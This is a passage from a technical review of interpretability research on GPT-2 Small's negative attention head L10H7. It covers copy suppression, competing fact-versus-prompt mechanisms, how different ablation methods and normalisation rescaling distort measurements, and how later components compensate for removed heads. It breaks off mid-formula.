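It is less clear what the head detects in the name movers' output. McDougall and colleagues split that output into the part along the unembedding direction of " John", which the query-key table describes, and the remainder. The remainder contributed slightly more to the head's preference for " John", and they don't know what it represents.

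The idealised keys are also incomplete. On the predictions where the head helps most, its two most-attended tokens had an average attention weight of 0.21. When McDougall and colleagues kept only the part of each key input that lies along the token's effective embedding, attention fell by a median of 0.09. The tables therefore describe a strong tendency in the weights, but they leave out much of what determines the head's attention on real text.

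### Removing everything except copy suppression

To measure how much of the head's behaviour the account explains, McDougall and colleagues designed an ablation that deletes everything the head does apart from copy suppression. If the account is complete, the model's predictions should stay the same. For each position in the text, the procedure is:

1. Split the head's output into one vector for each position it attends to. In the notation used earlier, the vector from position $j$ is $r_j = A_{ij} W_{OV}\, x_j$.
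2. Use the logit lens to find out how strongly the model predicts each earlier token as the next one. Keep the vectors from the 5% of earlier tokens with the highest predicted probability, and replace all the others with averages.
3. Reduce each remaining vector to its component along the attended token's own unembedding direction, and keep this component only if it is negative. With $\hat u_j$ for that direction, scaled to length 1, the result is $\min(0,\, r_j \cdot \hat u_j)\, \hat u_j$.
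4. Add up the vectors, use the sum as the head's direct contribution to the logits, and compare the new predictions with the original ones.

In the example, the vectors from "All", "'s", " fair" and " in" are replaced by averages. The vector from " love" keeps only the component that lowers the logit for " love".

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For original probabilities $\pi_k$ and new probabilities $\pi'_k$ it is

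$$D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi') = \sum_k \pi_k \ln\frac{\pi_k}{\pi'_k},$$

and it is zero if nothing has changed. McDougall and colleagues averaged the divergence over OpenWebText, once for the ablation that preserves copy suppression ($\overline{D}_{\text{CSPA}}$) and once for replacing the head's whole direct effect with its mean ($\overline{D}_{\text{MA}}$). The share of the effect explained is

$$1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{CSPA}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{MA}}}.$$

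A score of 100% means the preserved part reproduces the original predictions exactly, and 0% means it does no better than removing the head. The full procedure scored 76.9% overall and 88.1% on the 1% of predictions where removing the head changed the output most.

Restricting only which tokens the head reads from (step 2) preserved 95.2% of its effect, while restricting only what it writes (step 3) preserved 81.1%. Most of the missing effect therefore lies in directions other than the attended token's own. Some of it is probably suppression of variants, such as " prison" after " prisons", which step 3 preserves only as far as the two tokens' vectors overlap.

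### How much the 76.9% figure shows

The score is based on KL divergence, which grows with the square of the change when changes are small. An ablation that kept half of every logit change would leave an error half as large and a quarter of the divergence, so it would score 75%. A score of 76.9% therefore does not mean that the ablation preserves 76.9% of the head's effect on the logits.

The invented example from the first section shows the same thing with a larger change. There, the head lowers the logit of " love" by 2, which raises the probability of " war" from 50% to 88%. If an ablation kept half of that reduction, " war" would have a probability of 73%. The divergence from the original prediction would be 0.067, compared with 0.328 without the head, so the score would be 80%.

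If we instead measure the absolute change in loss on each token, an ablation that keeps half of the head's effect would score about 50% when the changes are small. McDougall and colleagues found that their ablation explained only 45% by this measure. The two results would be compatible if the ablation preserved roughly half of the head's effect on the logits.

McDougall and colleagues offer a different explanation for the gap. If the correct token has a very low probability, a change in its logit affects the loss but barely changes the KL divergence. Their ablation keeps only effects on strongly predicted tokens, so it leaves out these cases. The ablation accounted for 82% of the head's effect when measured by the net change in loss, where increases and decreases on different tokens cancel out.

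McDougall and colleagues ran the procedure on every head in layers 9 to 11. Head 10.7 had the highest score, but many others scored above 50%, and most of those are not negative heads. A high score is therefore only weak evidence that a head performs copy suppression. The case for head 10.7 also rests on the two weight tables and the interventions on its input.

The ablation also doesn't test whether predictions determine the head's attention weights, because step 2 selects which positions count but keeps the real weights. In a stricter test, McDougall and colleagues left the head's outputs alone and recalculated each attention score from only the part of the stream that lies along the attended token's unembedding direction. This explained just 25% of the effect.

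The stricter test failed especially often on capitalised words, such as proper nouns. McDougall and colleagues then included the directions of related word forms and fitted a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary, about 100,000 parameters. The score rose to 61% on text they had not used for fitting. Of 6,000 predictions, 57 still differed substantially from the original, and in 39 of these the head attended most to a capitalised word. They interpret this as their formula missing some cases of copy suppression, rather than the head having a second function. But a formula that needs so much fitting is weak support for the claim that the head simply reads off predictions.

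Even if L10H7 works by copy suppression, its output may not help on a given token. Removing the head's direct effect lowered the loss on almost as many tokens as it raised it. Copy suppression would explain this, because the head would suppress a predicted copy whether or not the copy was correct.

*Case Study*, a critique on a website about validity in interpretability research, points out that nobody has mapped when the head suppresses a copy and when it doesn't. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict exactly when suppression occurs or how strong it will be. *Case Study* also notes that McDougall and colleagues report no confidence intervals, and that they removed the head but never amplified it.

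### Strengthening the head

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) amplified L10H7 in *Competition of Mechanisms*, a study of how models choose between a fact they have learned and a false statement in the prompt. A typical prompt is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 Small usually repeats " Google". Heads L10H7 and L11H10 favour the true answer, " Apple", even though they attend to " Google".

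To change the heads' strength, Ortu and colleagues multiplied their attention from the last position to the false answer by a factor $\alpha$. Since a head's output is a weighted sum, this multiplies whatever it writes about that token. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, repeated the experiment on the same 10,000 prompts:

| Factor $\alpha$ | True answers out of 10,000 |
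|---|---|
| 0 | 65 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 412 |
| 2 | 1,377 |
| 5 | 5,032 |
| 10 | 5,274 |
| 100 | 70 |

Setting the factor to 0 stops heads 10.7 and 11.10 from suppressing the false answer, and true answers become even rarer. Moderate amplification makes true answers much more common, while extreme amplification makes the model produce other tokens instead. When Campregher and colleagues amplified random heads in the same layers by factors of up to 10, the model mostly kept giving the false answer, so the effect is specific to these two heads.

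These results could mean that the heads selectively suppress statements that contradict what the model knows, or that they suppress any copying. To test this, Campregher and colleagues put the true answer in the prompt: "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". If the heads suppressed only false statements, amplifying the heads should make little difference, but the share of correct answers fell below 90% at an amplification factor of 5 and below 70% at a factor of 10. Campregher and colleagues conclude that general copy suppression is the better explanation.

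The experiment shows that the heads don't ignore true answers entirely, because multiplying zero attention would have changed nothing. It doesn't show that they treat true and false statements equally, since they could attend much less to the true answer and still suppress it once researchers multiply that attention by 10. Comparing the heads' unmodified attention in the two kinds of prompt would address this.

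The heads also don't supply the facts that the model gives when they are strengthened. In 62% of GPT-2 Small's prompts, the true answer is part of the subject's name, as with "Microsoft" in "Microsoft Office 2007". With the heads strengthened by a factor of 10, the model gave the true answer to 71% of these prompts but only 23% of the others, where 45% of its answers were neither the true nor the false one. Making " Google" less likely helps only if some other component has already made the right answer the next most likely, and often that answer can be copied from elsewhere in the prompt.

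Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the role of the two heads but found a problem with the 10,000 prompts: without the false statement, GPT-2 Small's top prediction was correct on only 5,179 of them. On a corrected set of 6,098 prompts, strengthening the heads by a factor of 5 (which the paper calls "ablation") raised the share of true answers from 5% to 46%. The share rose only to 31% when the prompts used "Review" instead of "Redefine".

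Changing the prompt could work as well as changing the heads. When Dotsinski and colleagues turned the second sentence into a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", unmodified GPT-2 Small gave the true answer about half the time. They used somewhat different prompts for this test, so the comparison with 46% is approximate. The result suggests that the original format strongly encourages copying because it repeats a sentence almost word for word, and that the heads may be less important for ordinary questions.

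### Larger models

The evidence for the full mechanism comes mainly from GPT-2 Small. In the first version of their paper, from 2023, McDougall and colleagues also computed the query-key table for every head in GPT-2 Medium. Two heads stood out, and both were among the three most negative on the names task. The researchers found weaker suppression in Pythia models, which use separate matrices for embedding and unembedding and were trained without dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training). Copy suppression therefore does not depend on GPT-2's shared embedding matrix or its use of dropout.

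The Llama-2 results above (weaker suppression and no clear negative heads on the names task) cover only direct effects. They don't include the weight tables or the preserving ablation, so they don't show whether the Llama-2 heads respond to predictions as head 10.7 does.

Pythia-6.9B behaved much like GPT-2 Small in the experiments by Campregher and colleagues. Amplifying three heads that favour facts (17.28, 20.18 and 21.8) also made the model less likely to repeat a true statement. When these heads were amplified by a factor of 10, the model gave the correct answer less than 70% of the time, and most of its other answers were "the" or "also".

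The effects of heads in Pythia-6.9B depended more on subject matter than those in GPT-2 Small, where the influential heads varied in strength but always favoured the same side. Head 24.5 in Pythia-6.9B favoured the false answer when the answer was a location and the true one when it was a language. Its average effect was close to zero (0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.78), so ranking heads by average effect would miss it. Campregher and colleagues suggest that heads become more specialised as models grow, but they compared only two models, from different families.

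Llama 3.1 8B fits that trend less well. Dotsinski and colleagues found one head, 27.20, that clearly favoured the false answer, and many heads that each contributed a little to the true one. Disabling head 27.20, or multiplying the attention of the two heads that most favoured the true answer by 5, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. The mechanism may be spread over more heads in this model, or the logit lens may have missed the important ones.

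A looser form of suppression appears to be common in large models. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, scanned the output-value tables of six models, including Llama 3.1 70B, for 20 relations between tokens. These included pairing a country with its capital and copying, which pairs a token with itself. They counted a head as suppressing a relation if attending to the first token strongly lowered the second token's score in at least 15% of the pairs tested. In these models, 20–36% of the heads that implemented any relation suppressed at least one.

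This is a much looser criterion than the one McDougall and colleagues used for L10H7. A head that lowers " Paris" when it attends to " France" would meet it, even if the head never lowered " France" itself. Elhelo and Geva also did not examine the query-key side, so they cannot tell whether any of these heads attend to a token because the model is about to predict it.

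## Choosing how to remove a head

Removing a head means replacing its output with other numbers, because the model's later layers still need an input. The measured effect depends on which numbers the researcher chooses and which later parts of the model receive the change. These choices matter more for negative heads than for most components, because negative heads often have small effects. For example, removing L10H7's direct effect raises GPT-2 Small's average loss by only about a third of one percent.

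### Removing one head and no other

To remove one head, a researcher has to replace its output before the layer's output projection, the matrix that multiplies the stacked outputs of all the layer's heads. In GPT-2 Small, the stack holds 768 numbers, 64 per head. After the multiplication, every number is a mixture of all 12 heads, so zeroing 64 of them deletes a small part of each head's output.

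Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in existing code and measured its consequences in GPT-2 Small. The task was to complete the second copy of a four-word sequence. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured by the faulty and correct methods had a correlation of only 0.057, and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

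Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) remove single heads from such models, including Llama 3.1 8B, the same way they do from GPT-2. This works because each head still has its own slice of the output projection.

Even when a head is removed correctly, judging the effect requires a suitable measure and a comparison. GPT-2 Small completed 99.5% of Huang's sequences correctly, but the average log-probability of the right word was −0.83, which corresponds to a probability of about 44%. Removing a head could change that probability substantially without changing the top word, so accuracy would not show the effect on confidence.

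Removing any of the five most important heads lowered the log-probability by 0.41 on average, versus 0.05 for other heads from the same layers. However, four of the five were in the first two layers, and removing them also hurt performance on an unrelated arithmetic task. In a larger rerun, removing random sets of heads often did as much extra damage to copying (p = 0.27). Zeroing an early head may therefore disrupt the model generally, even when the effect on one task looks large and repeats on new examples.

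### What to put in place of the output

Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros. Mean ablation uses the head's average output over a set of reference texts, and resample ablation uses its output on another text chosen at random. Counterfactual ablation uses its output on a matched text, such as the same sentence with different names.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference between zero and mean ablation by splitting a head's output on text $x$ into its average and its variation:

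$$h(x) = \mu + \delta(x).$$

Zero ablation removes both parts, so it measures how the model performs without the head. Mean ablation keeps $\mu$ and measures what the head's response to this particular text adds.

Suppose a head lowers the logit of " love" by 2 after "All's fair in love and", and by 0.1 on average over other texts. If we count only the direct effect, zero ablation raises the logit by 2 and mean ablation by 1.9. Resample ablation might insert the head's output from a passage about Beijing. This would remove the suppression of " love" but would also lower the logit of " Beijing", which nothing in the sentence had made likely.

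The choice of reference texts matters for the same reason. If they all come from the names task, the head's average output probably lowers the logits of many names slightly, and mean ablation preserves that effect. Averaging over ordinary web text would preserve less of it.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can harm the model. Deletion removes the information that the head supplied about the text. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which makes later layers treat the text as a different one or puts them in a state that never occurred in training. The unwanted suppression of " Beijing" is an example of spoofing. Researchers usually want to measure only the effect of deletion.

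Li and Janson propose replacing the output with the constant vector that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\bigl(M(x, a),\, M(x)\bigr).$$

Here $M(x)$ is the original model's prediction, $M(x,a)$ is its prediction with the head's output set to $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them. The constant $a^*$ is found by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean. No replacement that ignores the input can do better on average. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, and its average damage can't be less than that of the best constant in the mixture.

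The comparison covered GPT-2 Small's attention heads and MLP blocks on the names task. For the median component, the table gives the damage under optimal ablation as a share of the damage under each other method. It also shows how closely each method's ranking of components matched the ranking from counterfactual ablation.

| Replacement | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
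|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

The optimal constant contains no information about the individual text, so any extra damage under zero, mean or resample ablation must come from spoofing. For the median component, spoofing accounts for almost nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation. Resample ablation also did more damage than mean ablation, even though it inserts outputs that the head actually produces.

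Optimal ablation has a drawback for studying confidence, because it picks the constant that keeps predictions closest to the original ones. If a head made every prediction flatter by a similar amount, the constant might reproduce part of that flattening, and the measurement would miss that part. Optimal ablation also requires a new optimisation for each head and task. Mean ablation over ordinary text takes less compute and doesn't choose its constant to preserve the model's confidence.

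The removal method can change which heads look important. Gong and colleagues ranked GPT-2 Small's heads by the effect of removing each one on the names task, then checked how often a known backup head ranked above a head of another kind. This happened 60% of the time with zero ablation, 69% with resampling and 75% with mean ablation; chance would give 50%.

The choice makes little difference in some settings where the removed heads have very large effects. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter most for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, reduced performance by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation. This difference is smaller than the variation between repeated runs. But removing a head like L10H7 changes the loss by only about 0.01, so an artefact too small to notice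 on GSM8K could be as large as the effect itself.

No replacement for a head's output keeps the model entirely in its ordinary range. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) showed in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions often push internal activations away from those a network produces naturally. Resampling, for example, inserts a real output, but its combination with the rest of the residual stream may be one that no text could produce.

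Such a shift may be harmless if it doesn't affect later layers. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes a more troubling case, in which an intervention gives the expected result through a pathway the model never normally uses. In a real network, nobody knows in advance which interventions work through the model's usual pathway. A change in confidence that appears under both mean and resample ablation is therefore better evidence than one that appears only when the head's output is set to zero.

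### Which later components receive the change

After a full ablation, every later layer recomputes its output from the altered stream. Olsson and colleagues also used a narrower version, pattern-preserving ablation, which takes two runs:

1. Run the unmodified model and record every head's attention weights.
2. Run it again with one head's output set to zero, and force all heads to use the recorded weights.

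If the other heads' attention patterns are held fixed when a head is removed, later heads read altered content but attend to the same positions as before. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) did something similar in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* to test whether particular heads make a model's predictions fit human reading times less well. They zeroed one head's attention weights and kept the original attention of all the others.

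In a model without MLPs, pattern-preserving ablation subtracts from the logits every term that passes through the removed head, apart from a rescaling by the normalisation, because each head acts linearly once the attention weights are fixed. Olsson and colleagues explain that MLPs complicate this in two ways. Removing a head can shift a neuron's input enough to stop the neuron working, even if the head had no meaningful role there. The removal can also appear harmless because a neuron that normally uses two heads works well enough with one.

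The choice between full and pattern-preserving ablation matters for L10H7 because a later negative head, L11H10, also attends to tokens that the model is about to predict. If L10H7 no longer suppresses " love", L11H10 should attend to " love" more and suppress it further. Pattern-preserving ablation largely prevents this response, which full ablation allows.

The narrowest removal changes only the direct path. The researcher leaves the head's output in the stream for all later layers, then replaces it in the final stream, just before the last normalisation. To remove only the indirect paths, the researcher takes the head's output out of the stream that later components receive but still includes it in the logits. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes rescaling a component's direct contribution to the logits from ablating it in the residual stream.

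For L10H7, McDougall and colleagues used mean ablation on OpenWebText:

| Paths removed | Increase in average loss |
|---|---|
| Direct path | 0.0102 |
| All indirect paths | 0.0016 |
| All indirect paths except the one through L11H10 | 0.0008 |

About half of the indirect effect depends on the link to L11H10. Cutting that link but leaving the direct path in place makes the model suppress " love" too much, because L10H7 still lowers the word's logit and L11H10, which no longer receives L10H7's output, lowers it again. McDougall and colleagues were surprised that the link made little difference to the KL divergence from the original predictions, which was 0.0032 with the link cut and 0.0030 with it intact.

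The direct and indirect increases don't add up to the effect of removing L10H7's whole output. When the direct path is missing too, the extra suppression by L11H10 helps replace what L10H7 would have done, so a full ablation probably raises the loss by less than 0.0118, the sum of the two increases. How much other heads and neurons compensate is a separate question from what L10H7 itself writes.

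### How removal rescales every logit

Removing a head usually changes the size of the residual stream, and therefore the divisor in the final normalisation, even when no later head or MLP changes its output. Rushing and Nanda derived how this affects a single logit.

Let $r$ be the final residual stream, $S$ the normalisation's divisor and $u$ the token's row of the unembedding. Leaving out fixed constants, the token's logit is

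$$\ell = \frac{r \cdot u}{S}.$$

An ablation adds some vector $\Delta h$ to the stream and changes the divisor to $S'$. The new logit is

$$\ell' = \frac{r\cdot u + \Delta h \cdot u}{S'} = \frac{S}{S'}\left(\ell + \Delta\text{DE}\right),$$

where $\Delta\text{DE} = \Delta h \cdot u / S$ is the change in the head's direct effect, measured with the original divisor. Subtracting $\ell$ gives the change in the logit:

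$$\Delta \ell = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\ell + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Rushing and Nanda derived this formula for a last-layer head in a model such as Pythia, where a layer's attention and MLP receive the same input, so ablating the head doesn't change any other component's output. The formula also holds for a direct-path ablation of any head, since only the final residual stream changes. It applies equally to RMSNorm, which Llama models use.

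The factor $S/S'$ is the same for every token, so it works like temperature, a setting that divides all logits by a number $T$ before softmax. Here $T = S'/S$. When $S/S'$ is above 1, the temperature is below 1 and the model is more confident. Two models could therefore differ in confidence but rank all tokens in the same order.

Take a head that supports the correct token. The token's logit is 15, the ablation changes the head's direct effect by −0.5, and the ratio is 1.02. Then

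$$\Delta\ell = 0.02 \times 15 + 1.02 \times (-0.5) = 0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21.$$

The normalisation has hidden more than half of the head's contribution. A ratio only 2% above 1 has a large effect because it multiplies the whole logit of 15, which is the sum of contributions from many components.

For a negative head with a direct effect of −0.5, ablation changes that effect by +0.5. The result then depends on the direction in which the normalisation moves:

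| Ratio $S/S'$ | From rescaling | From the direct effect | Total change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | +0.30 | +0.51 | +0.81 |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| 0.98 | −0.30 | +0.49 | +0.19 |

The normalisation exaggerates the head's suppression when the ratio is above 1 and hides most of it when the ratio is below 1.

These changes in a single logit overstate how much rescaling affects competition between the leading tokens, because rescaling raises or lowers their logits together. Suppose the suppressed token starts at 15 and a rival, which the head does not affect directly, starts at 14. After the ablation, the lead grows from 1 to 1.53, 1.50 or 1.47 for the three ratios in the table, so rescaling barely matters. It matters more against an unlikely token with a logit of 5, where the lead grows from 10 to 10.71, 10.50 or 10.29. Normalisation therefore mainly affects how much probability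 goes to the thousands of unlikely tokens, which counts towards entropy but has less effect on a choice between two close answers.

### When the ratio is above or below 1

For zero ablation, the direction follows from the size of the stream after subtracting the head's output $h$:

$$\|r - h\|^2 = \|r\|^2 - 2\,r\cdot h + \|h\|^2.$$

Removing a head's output $h$ from the residual stream $r$ reduces the stream's size if $r \cdot h$ is more than half of $\|h\|^2$, which happens when $h$ points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream. Rushing and Nanda suggest this is common, especially when a head strongly predicts the correct token, because other components are probably predicting it too.

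They measured the ratio for head L11H2 of Pythia-160M on a million tokens from The Pile, the Pythia models' training dataset. Among the 2% of tokens where the head had the highest direct effect, the ratio was above 1 for 90.66% with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

Zero ablation can reverse the sign of a result. For another head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, it reduced the size of the residual stream by around 5%. When the final LayerNorm divides by a number 5% smaller, a logit of 15 rises by about 0.8, which outweighs the loss of a direct effect of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda found cases in which zeroing a head raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token. A researcher who looked only at the change in logit would mistake such a head for a negative head.

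The size of this problem varies between heads. In GPT-2 Small, zero ablation of L11H3 changed the divisor much more than the other methods did, but for another head in the last layer, all three methods had similar effects. That head is labelled L11H11 in the paper's text and L11H10 in the figure's caption, so it is unclear whether this is the negative head.

Rushing and Nanda estimated how much normalisation compensates for a removed head across models. They resampled each head, measured how much the direct effects of later heads and MLPs changed, and attributed the rest of the compensation to normalisation. On average across many layers, normalisation offset around 30% of the removed head's direct effect.

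The 30% figure is only a rough guide. Some tokens gave extreme percentages, so Rushing and Nanda clipped every value to between 0 and 100% before averaging. They note that the same average could arise if the normalisation fully offset the direct effect on 30% of tokens and did nothing on the others. Elsewhere they use 30% for a different quantity, the share of all self-repair, meaning all the compensation for an ablation.

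L11H2 was also chosen as an example because it shows the effect well, and the selected tokens are those where a head raises the correct answer most. Negative heads may behave differently. L10H7 writes against a prediction already in the stream, so its output may point partly in the opposite direction to the stream. Removing it could then increase the stream's size and give a ratio below 1. This is an inference from the geometry, not a measurement. The head's output also has components unrelated to the suppressed token, which could change whether the stream grows or shrinks.

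### When to freeze the normalisation

Freezing the normalisation means reusing the divisors from the unmodified run in the ablated run. The ratio is then exactly 1, so only the change in direct effect remains in the formula. Rushing and Nanda recommend either freezing the normalisation or avoiding zero ablation, to keep the model closer to its usual state.

Freezing the normalisation divisors makes sense for finding which tokens a head raises or lowers, or which heads belong to a circuit. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) does this when estimating a head's importance from gradients, so that the rescaling doesn't make the head look less important. Gong and colleagues tested freezing directly, using a method that looks for backup heads by comparing the effect of removing each head before and after removing the name movers. The method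 ranked a known backup head above another head 94.1% of the time when the divisors could change, and 98.3% of the time when they were frozen. With freezing, the backup heads kept about 80% of their increase in effect, while the increase in other heads mostly disappeared.

The main measurement of confidence and calibration should let the normalisation be recomputed after the head is removed. A model running without the head would use the new divisor, and the resulting change in temperature would be part of its confidence. Freezing the divisor at its original value would instead score a model whose final vector no longer has its normal size.

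Running the ablation once with the divisors frozen and once with them free separates the two causes. If confidence rises by the same amount both times, the cause is the loss of the head's token-specific output. If most of the rise disappears when the divisors are frozen, removing the head has mainly changed the temperature, and the rise is poor evidence that the head suppresses any particular token. Some neurons, called entropy neurons, also control confidence by changing the temperature.

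## Allowing for other components that compensate

Besides the final normalisation, later heads and neurons can make an ablation misrepresent a head. They receive a residual stream without the head's output, and their own outputs often change in a way that offsets the loss, which researchers call self-repair. A head with a large direct effect may therefore look unimportant when removed.

Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the part of the change in a token's logit that the head's own output doesn't account for:

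$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Under this definition, rescaling by the normalisation counts as self-repair too. The table works it out for a helpful head and a negative head, assuming that the replacement output has no direct effect of its own:

| Head | Direct effect before | Change in direct effect | Change in logit | Self-repair |
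|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Negative | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.2 | −0.3 |

Removing the helpful head should lower the logit by 0.5 but lowers it by only 0.2, so the rest of the model has restored 0.3. Removing the negative head should raise the logit by 0.5 but raises it by only 0.2, so the rest of the model now lowers it by 0.3 more than before. In both cases, the logit changes by only 40% of the head's direct effect.

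We should therefore expect negative self-repair for a negative head. For a helpful head, negative self-repair means that the logit fell by more than the head's direct effect, because later components worked less well without their usual input. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage and don't count it as repair.

Removing a negative head might make a model only slightly more confident because other components suppress the same tokens in its place. The measurement would be correct for the ablated model but would understate the head's effect in the intact one.

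### How later components compensate

In the names task, backup heads such as 11.2 normally contribute little. When the name movers are missing, the backup heads attend to " John" more and copy it.

Negative heads compensate by suppressing less. Without the name movers' prediction of " John", L10H7 has less to suppress, so its direct effect moves from strongly negative towards zero. The " John" logit therefore ends up higher than the loss of the name movers alone would suggest, even though no component has added support for it.

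Some MLP neurons behave in a similar way. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a token's logit and later neurons respond by subtracting $0.7x$. If the neurons stop subtracting once the head is removed, which Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure, the logit falls by only $0.3x$, and the ablation understates the head's direct effect by $0.7x$. Anti-erasure requires the neurons to respond to the head's output. If an earlier component had triggered both the head and the neurons, the neurons would keep subtracting after the head's removal.

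To look for such neurons, they resample-ablated head L10H11 of Pythia-160M, which sits just before the last MLP layer. They selected the 2% of tokens where that layer compensated most, and for each token found the neuron that contributed most to the compensation. That neuron usually lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation.

A few neurons can provide much of the compensation. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, a single neuron offset 10% of head L30H8's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens tested, which were the ones where the head's direct effect was largest. But different neurons compensate on different text. For head L10H11, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of tokens. Researchers therefore can't deal with anti-erasure by removing a fixed list of neurons along with the head.

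Choosing the top neuron on each token also makes the process look simpler than it is. Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 40% of the neurons in the layer change their direct effects by small amounts that largely cancel out.

### Removing the name movers

McDougall and colleagues measured how much negative heads contribute to self-repair on the names task. They ablated GPT-2 Small's name movers and recorded the direct effect of every later component on the logit difference, before ($x_c$) and after ($y_c$). Component $c$'s share of the self-repair is

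$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}.$$

L10H7 and L11H10 together accounted for 39%. (The text describes an ablation of all three name movers. The figure's caption mentions only those in layer 9, and the third, 10.0, appears among the heads that respond.)

The denominator is a net change, so components that move against the repair make it smaller, and the shares of the compensating components can add up to more than 100%. The figure also leaves out rescaling because it includes only changes in direct effects.

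Negative and backup heads both raise the logit difference after the ablation, but they respond to the name movers in opposite ways:

| Head type | While name movers copy " John" | After their removal |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Attends to " John" more and lowers its logit | Attends less, so lowers it less |
| Backup | Attends to " John" less | Attends more, so raises its logit more |

McDougall and colleagues inferred these attention responses from the weights, by multiplying the name movers' output-value matrices with the later heads' query-key matrices.

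In the 2023 version of the paper, McDougall and colleagues then tested whether the later heads respond to the part of the name movers' output along the unembedding direction of " John". They took the change in output caused by ablating the name movers and L10H7, and edited it into the later heads' queries. In one condition they kept only the part along that direction, and in another they removed that part. They kept the normalisation frozen throughout.

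For most backup heads, removing the part of the name movers' output that lies along the unembedding direction made little difference, so these heads must respond mainly to other, unidentified information in that output. Negative heads do use the unembedding direction, but it explains only part of their response. The logit lens, which reads predictions along unembedding directions, is therefore a poor guide to when a backup head will compensate.

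### Why the two negative heads need a joint test

L11H10 also compensates when L10H7 is missing, by suppressing the predicted token more strongly. L10H7 can't compensate for L11H10 at the same position, because it writes its output before L11H10 does.

On web text the link between the heads has little effect on the average loss. On the names task it seems to matter far more. Wang and colleagues reported the following logit differences for their isolated 26-head circuit:

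| Negative heads removed | Logit difference | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | |
| 11.10 | 3.13 | +0.03 |
| 10.7 | 3.27 | +0.17 |
| Both | 4.07 | +0.97 |

The two separate changes add up to 0.20, about a fifth of the joint effect. A researcher who removed one head at a time would conclude that neither mattered much.

Removing either head has little effect, probably for different reasons. When L10H7 is removed, L11H10 compensates. When L11H10 is removed, L10H7 has already lowered the name's logit, so there is little left to suppress.

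In the full model, swapping either head's output along only its direct path greatly increased the logit difference, so L11H10 probably has more effect than it appears to in the isolated circuit. Tests of whether negative heads restrain confidence should still remove the two heads both together and separately.

### Whole layers and ordinary text

Self-repair also occurs outside GPT-2 and the names task. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and tracked the logit of the model's top prediction. They ablated one attention or MLP layer at a time, replacing its output with outputs from 15 other prompts.

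They expected ablating a layer to do at least as much damage as losing its direct effect, since later layers would also lose an input. For most layers and prompts, it did less damage. In one example, when they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more. The other attention layers hardly changed, while several late MLP layers, which had been lowering the top token's logit, lowered it less.

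"The Hydra Effect" describes a later attention layer contributing more after an earlier one is ablated, and names this after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. The paper notes that the name overstates the finding, since sometimes only one head grows and the compensation is usually incomplete. The effects were strongest when middle layers were ablated, with later layers restoring about 70% of the lost logit.

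Compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where a straight-line fit between the layer's direct effect and the compensation explained 92% of the variance. That figure measures how regular the compensation was, not how much of the logit it restored. Almost all of the compensation at that layer came from MLPs erasing less, and little came from other components taking over the layer's role.

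Rushing and Nanda looked for the same pattern with smaller ablations and more varied text, resampling individual heads on a million tokens of The Pile in several model families. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was incomplete and varied widely.

For some heads in Pythia-410M, such as L20H14, the head's direct effect on a token had no clear relation to the change in the token's logit after the head was ablated. On some tokens the compensation exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing a head that supported the correct token made that token more likely. Ablating single heads gave no cleaner results than ablating whole layers, although Rushing and Nanda had thought it would because ablating a whole layer might be too drastic. They reject any simple rule such as "late heads are 70% repaired".

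This variation matters for calibration, which depends on how errors are distributed across confidence levels. If other components fully compensate for a removed negative head on confident predictions but not on uncertain ones, the average self-repair will poorly predict the change in expected calibration error.

### Compensation in larger models

In November 2026, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, split self-repair on the names task into separate parts. They zeroed the heads that retrieve the correct name and measured

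$$H = D - R - B - N.$$

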